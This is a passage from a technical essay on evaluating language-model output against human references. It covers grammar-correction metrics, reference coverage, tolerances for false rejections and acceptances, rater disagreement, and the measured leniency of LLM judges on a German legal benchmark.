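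Rozovskaya and Roth found that only the first-ranked outputs under-correct. On the dataset in the table above, the reference makes 202 changes, the first output 125 and the tenth 220. This fits the incentive well, because the systems can produce bolder corrections, and training on single references would lead them to rank those corrections lower. Rozovskaya and Roth, however, present the finding as contrary to Choshen and Abend's claim.

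A recent method shows that making fewer changes can still raise a system's score substantially. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) have a language model correct each sentence eight times, then keep only the changes that recur in enough of the samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of web texts with few errors, keeping only the changes found in all eight samples worked best. It raised $F_{0.5}$ from 22.9 to 36.9, although recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1.

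Goto and colleagues regard the discarded changes as over-correction, and many must have been. For example, the model sometimes added remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence". But the filter also discards valid corrections that are unusual, and $F_{0.5}$ doesn't distinguish these from over-corrections. On a dataset whose references allow fluent rewriting, the best thresholds fell to between one and three samples out of eight, and even at those thresholds $F_{0.5}$ dropped for two of the three models. How much a stricter filter helps therefore depends partly on what the annotators chose to write.

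Developers can also put the incentive into a model's training. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a Chinese correction model with a reward that partly counteracts it. The model gets 2.1 points for a correction that matches a reference and 0.1 for any other change to a faulty sentence, and it loses 0.05 for leaving a faulty sentence unchanged. A valid correction that no reference covers therefore scores slightly better than no correction, but only about a twentieth as much as one that matches a reference.

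### How many references are enough

In dialogue, correlation with human ratings levels off at four to eight references. Gupta and colleagues infer that this many references give "sufficient coverage of the response space". That seems inconsistent with results from grammar correction, a much more constrained task, where 20 references cover only half of what people write.

The two findings are compatible because ranking answers takes far fewer references than covering the valid set. Suppose 20 references cover half of people's corrections, and the judge requires an exact match. A perfect corrector scores 0.5. A second system that makes a valid correction 60% of the time, and also chooses among valid ones as people do, scores 0.3. Both scores are half of what they should be, but the order is right. The correlation with human ratings would therefore look good, and more references would hardly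 improve it.

A third system might also be valid 60% of the time but stick to common corrections, so that the references cover 90% of its valid ones. It would score 0.54 and beat the perfect corrector. A few references are therefore enough for ranking when the candidates are about equally likely to be covered. That was probably roughly true of Gupta and colleagues' candidates, since four of the five for each conversation came from models of the same period, which tended to give common replies.

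The levelling-off could also come from the metrics. Even the best had a correlation below 0.3, so their other errors may have ended the improvement long before extra references stopped adding new replies.

Choshen and Abend criticise an earlier study of grammar correction for treating a levelling-off as a sign that the references covered most of the probability. They add that a correlation test can't detect a metric's bias towards systems that make few corrections unless the test includes some systems that make more.

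SEEDA, a benchmark for grammar-correction metrics, now allows this. It has human judgments of 12 systems' corrections, and two sets of fluent human rewrites can be added. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares metrics with and without the rewrites. The figures are Pearson correlations between the metrics' average scores and people's ranking of the systems.

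| Metric | 12 systems | With two sets of human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT (matches changes with a reference's) | 0.386 | −0.576 |
| BERTScore (compares meaning with a reference's) | −0.031 | −0.513 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, judging changes without a reference | 0.584 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4, judging fluency without a reference | 0.974 | 0.981 |

Two unusual points out of just 14 strongly influence a Pearson correlation. ERRANT's rank correlation fell less, from 0.364 to −0.130, and one word-overlap metric, GLEU, improved. Comparisons of individual sentences show the same pattern, though. When one correction came from a system that rewrites freely and the other from a traditional system, ERRANT agreed with people's preference 40% of the time, BERTScore 30%, and GPT-4.1 mini 72%.

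Low coverage affects pass/fail judgments more than rankings. If half of the valid answers score too low, a ranking of systems may still be correct, but a pass/fail judge fails each of those answers.

### Fluent rewrites by language models

Systems that edit heavily are now the norm, because language models tend to rewrite a sentence for fluency where older systems changed a word or two. Li and colleagues chose Chinese datasets partly because such rewrites score low on the English benchmarks.

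Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, checked how many of the mismatches are real mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on learners' essays and collected 1,730 of its corrections that differed from the reference. Two other language models judged each one, and two people decided the cases where the models disagreed, roughly a third of the total. The judges preferred GPT-4o's correction in 36% of cases and the reference in 26%, and considered them equally valid in 38%. A judge that failed every correction that differed from the reference would therefore have made false rejections in about three quarters of these cases. Language models decided most of the cases and may favour a style like their own, but even a much lower rate of false rejections would be a serious problem for a pass/fail judge.

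Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's $F_{0.5}$ on the same type of essay from 0.459 to 0.660. Some of this gain is probably real, but some may come from learning which valid corrections these annotators prefer. Labib and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model corrected 96% of spelling errors but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns and 48% of wrongly chosen verbs. They attribute the low figures to weak contextual reasoning. But they counted an error as corrected only if the change matched the reference, so a reference that omits many valid word choices would produce the same pattern even if the model chose words perfectly.

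Simplification has similar problems. In *Redefining Simplicity* (2025), human raters frequently preferred GPT-4o's simplifications to the human references. A reference-based metric can't capture this preference because it gives the reference itself the top score. With several references, however, SARI, the usual metric for simplification, can give a low score even to an answer identical to one of them if the others differ, because it combines the references instead of using the closest one. Choshen and Abend found that a perfect simplifier scores only about 0.45, however many references there are. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) used SARI as a training reward because there was no reference-free metric in Catalan, and acknowledges that this kept the model tied to the reference simplifications.

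### Judges that recognise meaning

Most of the 1,351 corrections differ only in wording. Nearly all 44 corrections of the sentence about relatives mean that the relatives may have the same risk of disease, so a judge that recognised every paraphrase would treat them as just a few answers. Coverage in grammar correction must be far higher than 0.5 when measured by meaning.

Similarity of meaning is still a poor test of a correction, as BERTScore's results show. A sentence with an error usually means nearly the same as the corrected version, so leaving the error in barely lowers the score, while a thorough rewrite moves further from the reference. The judge has to decide whether an unfamiliar change is right.

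Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, built a judge for exactly this decision. When a system makes a change that no reference contains, three language models in turn consider whether the result is grammatical, keeps the meaning and reads better. Their final verdict matched human labels 91% of the time, and they accepted 85% of the valid changes. In the example of the timid system, this would raise the effective coverage from 0.3 to

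$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.85 \approx 0.9,$$

so correcting would earn credit with a probability of 0.54 and clearly beat doing nothing. For routine scoring, Zhan and colleagues trained a smaller and cheaper model, which was right 79% of the time.

Their complete metric combines these rechecked changes with a fluency score from GPT-2, and it reached a correlation of 0.974 on SEEDA with the fluent rewrites included. This correlation is weaker evidence for rechecking than it appears, because when they tuned the metric for it, the best setting on both halves of the benchmark gave all the weight to fluency and none to the changes. The agreement with human labels is better evidence that rechecking works.

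A language model can also automate Rozovskaya and Roth's method. The survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a metric that scores a system's output by its similarity to a version that a language model has improved. This metric has the same strengths and weaknesses as the revised candidates in *RevisEval*.

None of this fully applies to open-ended prompts. In grammar correction, the original sentence determines the meaning, so a judge can check any unfamiliar change against it. A reply to the emergency call has no such source text, so when its aim differs from that of every reference, the judge is effectively working without a reference and may be too lenient.

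### What a small spread can miss

Low coverage also distorts the tolerance, making the judge stricter when it should be more lenient. Suppose again that 80% of people would accept the invitation to dance and 20% would decline. The probability that five independent references are all acceptances is $0.8^5$, or 0.33. When they are, their small spread makes the pass mark strict, so the judge fails a polite refusal.

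The guarantees from ranking don't prevent a judge from rejecting valid answers that no reference covers. When 20% of valid answers are refusals, all five references are acceptances about 33% of the time. If the judge fails refusals in those cases, it wrongly rejects $0.2 \times 0.33$, or about 7%, of all valid answers. That is well within the 17% limit that five references can guarantee, but all of these errors affect people who decline, and about a third of their answers fail.

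The Good–Turing estimate doesn't reveal the missing answers here either. Five acceptances all share an aim, so $n_1$ is zero, and so is the estimated probability of an unseen aim. But if 45% of people would decline, five references would still all be acceptances about 5% of the time. Rarer aims are missed more often: an aim that one person in ten would choose is absent from five references 59% of the time, and an open prompt may have many such aims.

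Averaging the estimate over similar prompts would at least show how often this happens, and an evaluator could then widen the tolerance for the whole category. For a single prompt, asking each writer for a second answer, as suggested earlier, is a cheaper safeguard than recruiting more writers. Someone who has just accepted the invitation can easily write a polite refusal when asked for a different reply.

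## Checking the calibrated judge against human verdicts

The leave-one-out scores of valid references show how often the judge would fail people's good answers, and an evaluator can set the tolerance to keep that rate low. But the references include no bad answers, so they can't show how often the judge would pass one. A judge that passes everything would meet any limit on false rejections. To measure false acceptances, the evaluator needs answers that people have already judged to be bad.

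### Testing with bad answers

Bad answers can be irrelevant, contradict the prompt, copy it, or be fluent but wrong. A judge may catch one kind and miss another, so a test set should include all four. The table gives an invented example in which a judge marks 100 valid answers and 100 bad ones, from many prompts, at two tolerances. The pass mark is $k$ standard deviations below the mean human score, so a larger $k$ makes the judge more lenient.

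| Kind of answer | Example for the emergency call | Number tested | Pass at $k=1$ | Pass at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Is anyone hurt? | 100 | 84 | 96 |
| Irrelevant | When was this song released? | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradictory | I'm glad nothing has happened. | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| Fluent but wrong | The police don't deal with break-ins. | 25 | 6 | 14 |
| Copied from the prompt | I would like to report a break-in. | 25 | 2 | 6 |

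Moving from $k=1$ to $k=2$ cuts false rejections from 16% to 4% but raises false acceptances from 12% to 32%. An evaluator who had tested only irrelevant answers would have seen false acceptances rise from 0% to 4%, and would probably have chosen the looser tolerance, $k=2$.

Which tolerance is better depends on the share of bad answers among those the judge grades in use, and on how much harm each kind of error does. If 10% of 1,000 answers are bad, the strict tolerance gives 156 wrong verdicts and the loose one 68. If half are bad, the strict tolerance gives 140 and the loose one 180. With 10% bad answers, the strict tolerance is better only if passing a bad answer does more than 5.4 times as much harm as failing a good one.

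Small test sets leave error rates uncertain. If none of 25 irrelevant answers passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 11% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). An evaluator who uses these counts to pick $k$ should measure the final error rates on different prompts, because the chosen $k$ will partly fit chance features of the first prompts.

Some existing datasets include bad answers. DailyDialog++ has as many invalid replies as valid ones, so an evaluator could set the tolerance on half of the conversations and measure both error rates on the rest. The invalid replies contain words from the conversation, which makes them a hard test for a judge that counts words. A modern language model would probably identify most of them. In TimeTravel, each story's original ending can serve as a bad answer because it no longer fits the changed story, though it closely resembles the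 good endings.

Answers that are fluent but wrong are harder to find. The most realistic source is the model under evaluation, but a good model makes few mistakes. If 5% of its answers are bad, people have to read 200 answers to find about ten. Using two test sets therefore makes sense. A random sample of the model's answers shows how common each kind of mistake is, and a larger collection of bad answers shows how often the judge misses each kind. People should check the collection as well, because if it includes a good answer by mistake and the judge passes it, that will be wrongly counted as a false acceptance.

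### Varied answers and divided raters

All of this assumes that people agree on which answers are bad. *Rater disagreement* is how much people's verdicts on the same answer differ, while the spread among references is how much the answers people write differ.

Suppose three people reply to "Would you like to dance?" with "I'd love to", "Sorry, I've hurt my knee" and "Only if you lead". The replies differ a lot, so the spread is high, but there is no rater disagreement because any sensible rater would accept all three. Now suppose someone replies, "With you? That's brave." Some raters will take this as friendly teasing and others as an insult, so they disagree even though a single reply has no spread.

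A wide tolerance suits varied answers that everyone accepts, but it doesn't help with the teasing reply, because some people will disagree with any verdict the judge gives. A tolerance loose enough to pass that reply would also pass unrelated answers that everyone would reject.

A majority vote hides disagreement among raters without removing it. If 40% of people would reject an answer, a panel of three independent raters rejects it 35% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time, so no judge could reliably match both. An evaluator should report the judge's error rates separately for answers on which the raters agree, since a mismatch there is much more likely to be the judge's mistake.

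Experts disagree too. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the exam's mean.

### Letting raters accept more than one verdict

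A single rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can occur because the rater lacks context, such as the tone in which someone said "That's brave", or because the instructions don't define the standard, such as how rude a reply must be to fail. Raters usually have to pick one verdict anyway, which discards information about the others they found reasonable.

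The table shows how. The percentages are invented, and raters who find both verdicts reasonable choose between them at random when forced.

| Reply | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "acceptable" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The forced choices are identical for A and B, but 40% of raters firmly reject A and nobody firmly rejects B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't in general distinguish such cases unless the options let raters express every combination of answers they find reasonable. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

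Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every verdict that could reasonably apply, which they call a *response set*. For each verdict, the evaluator calculates the share of raters who included it. "Acceptable" gets 60% for A and 100% for B, while "unacceptable" gets 40% and 80%. The judge answers the same question several times, and the evaluator compares the judge's shares with the raters' shares using the mean squared difference. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat unclear cases. A content filter might block anything that at least a fifth of raters consider possibly toxic, while a judge of creative replies might pass anything that most raters consider possibly acceptable.

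Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the validation method affects which judge is chosen. In the preprint, they ran eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the models were ranked by agreement with forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when response sets were used instead, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's. The final version, with nine models, reports that judges selected by the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

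The ranking changes because judges handle unclear cases differently. When a model had to choose one verdict on a summary's fluency and chose the negative one, the estimated probability that it also judged the positive verdict reasonable ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. Two judges can therefore rate the same verdicts as reasonable but choose different ones when they must give only one.

A large caveat to these results is that the human response sets were partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various probabilities that a person who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of probabilities from the models' behaviour. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead if people often find both verdicts acceptable, but not how often they do. When the assumed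 probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full distribution of forced choices, instead of just the majority verdict, worked nearly as well as using response sets.

It may also be unnecessary to collect response sets for every answer. In the same experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how forced choices relate to response sets. When that estimate was applied to the remaining items, the judges selected were almost as good as those selected using response sets for every item. The estimate assumes that people resolve unclear cases fairly uniformly, which may not be true for a joke that only some groups find offensive.

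### Could the judge replace a rater?

If raters disagree, a judge can't agree with all of them, and it shouldn't be required to agree with them more than they agree with one another. The Alternative Annotator Test, introduced earlier for comparing texts, can apply this standard to verdicts. It leaves out one rater and checks whether the judge agrees with the others as well as that rater does.

The allowance for cost, $\varepsilon$, lets the judge do slightly worse than that rater. Suppose the judge and a rater agree equally well with the other raters on 68 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 12, and the rater does better on 20. The judge does at least as well on 80% of the answers and the rater on 88%, so the judge loses if there is no allowance. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge's 80% is above the 73% it has to exceed. But Calderon and colleagues also require statistical evidence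 that the true difference is within the allowance, and a $t$-test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the judge doesn't beat this rater. The p-value falls below 0.02 with 400 answers and the same percentages, or with the original 100 answers and an allowance of 0.20. The full test then corrects for making several comparisons at once.

Nagl and colleagues use the allowances Calderon and colleagues recommend, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. The larger allowance for experts makes the test easier to pass, although Nagl and colleagues describe it as stricter. It is larger because an expert's time costs more, which doesn't affect how much error a user can tolerate. An evaluator whose judge will make important decisions may want a smaller allowance even if experts are expensive.

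Calderon and colleagues tried six models with several prompting methods on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. But passing doesn't guarantee a low rate of false acceptances. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are valid and the raters always give the right verdict. A judge that accepts everything does as well as each rater on 95% of the answers, and each rater does as well as the judge on all of them. With 100 answers, this difference of 0.05 is significantly below an allowance of 0.15, so the useless judge beats every rater. If half of the answers were bad, it would lose to every rater. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, but an evaluator should still include plenty of bad answers and check the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections.

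The original test also needs the same group of raters to mark every item, which is often impractical when many people each rate a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and at least three human verdicts for each.
2. Measure how well these verdicts agree.
3. Replace one human verdict per item with the judge's and measure agreement again.
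4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, agreement falls by less than a set margin.

They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people, the margin for the standard panel size is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h).$$

The judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to 10%. If people's agreement is 0.8, the judge may lower it by up to 0.02, and if their agreement is 0.4, by up to 0.06. This resembles a tolerance that widens with the spread among references, but the margin depends on how much people's verdicts differ rather than how much their answers differ.

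Correcting for chance also helps detect the judge that accepts everything. In the example with 95 valid answers, three raters who are always right have an agreement of 1, so the margin is zero. Replacing one of them with this judge lowers agreement to about 0.48, so the judge clearly fails.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 11 of which the older tests couldn't handle. With a standard prompt, the models passed as judges in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on one task needs to be tested again on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

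The test is meaningful only when the raters agree somewhat, and Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement of at least 0.2. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, because the test compares it with a typical member of the whole pool. If most raters like teasing replies and a minority find them insulting, a judge that always sides with the majority may pass. An evaluator who cares about the minority's view can run the test separately within each group.

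### Leniency on average and on single answers

Calibration on human answers may also fail to carry over to a model's answers. *BenGER* allows a check, because its reviewers marked both. Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions to 15 legal cases. For each case, one solution was written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source. Six language-model judges marked the same solutions out of 100, using an expert's reference solution and instructions to give comparable credit for defensible alternatives. The pass mark was 50.

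A judge's *offset* is its score minus the average of the three reviewers' scores, so a positive offset means the judge is lenient. The table gives average offsets in points, with standard deviations in brackets. The human solutions include those written with AI.

| Judge | 30 human solutions | 15 model solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (main judge) | −0.01 (13.4) | −0.5 (16.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 (13.9) | 1.4 (11.0) |
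| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 (13.0) | 6.9 (13.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1 (14.9) | 5.8 (17.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 (15.3) | 18.2 (8.4) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.7 (15.0) | 16.7 (13.5) |

(Opus scored only 28 of the human solutions.)

The main judge had almost no average offset on human solutions, but its scores for individual solutions were often far from the reviewers'. If the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.4, 46% of solutions get a score more than 10 points away from the reviewers' average. A solution that the reviewers put at 60, well above the pass mark, would fail about 23% of the time. The average offset is also uncertain. With 30 solutions, its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +5 points, and one of three repeat runs gave −3.5.

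Some of the scatter comes from the reviewers. Their highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points for one reviewer and 8 for the average of three. If the judge's errors are independent of the reviewers', subtracting the variance of the reviewers' average leaves a standard deviation of about 11 points for the judge, slightly less than for a single reviewer. This rough estimate suggests that replacing the judge with one human grader wouldn't make single verdicts more reliable. Averaging repeated runs wouldn't help much either, because the main judge's scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points between runs.

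The Alternative Annotator Test is consistent with this for human solutions. The main judge and Opus each beat three of the five reviewers, which is enough to pass, and the other four judges failed. On model solutions, all six judges failed, and the main judge beat none of the reviewers. Neither result is firm, because each reviewer had marked only 14 to 21 of the human solutions and 7 to 11 of the model ones, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. For example, the main judge did better than one reviewer on six of nine model solutions, but this was too few to count as a win. But it did as well as another reviewer on only one of 11, which is hard to attribute to a small sample.

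Differences in leniency between human and model solutions are a more serious problem for a judge calibrated on human references. Gemini was 6.8 points too generous to human solutions and 18.2 points too generous to model ones. Subtracting the offset measured on human answers would still leave Gemini's scores for model solutions about 11 points too high. A tolerance based on human answers would have the same fault, and nobody would notice until people marked some of the model's answers. Five of the six judges were more lenient towards model solutions, though for most of them the difference could be due to chance.

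Leniency hardly affected the ranking of models. Nagl and colleagues had all six judges score solutions by 12 models, and the other judges' rankings correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% with Opus to 88% with Qwen. Subtracting each judge's offset narrowed the range to 46% to 62%. Gemini's pass rate dropped from 74%, the second highest, to 46%, the lowest, which suggests that a single number doesn't describe its leniency well. An offset measured on weak solutions may be wrong for strong ones, and a pass/fail judge's accuracy matters most near the pass mark. An evaluator who can collect only a limited number of human verdicts should therefore collect many of them on model answers that score close to the mark, and also keep a random sample for estimating the overall error rates.
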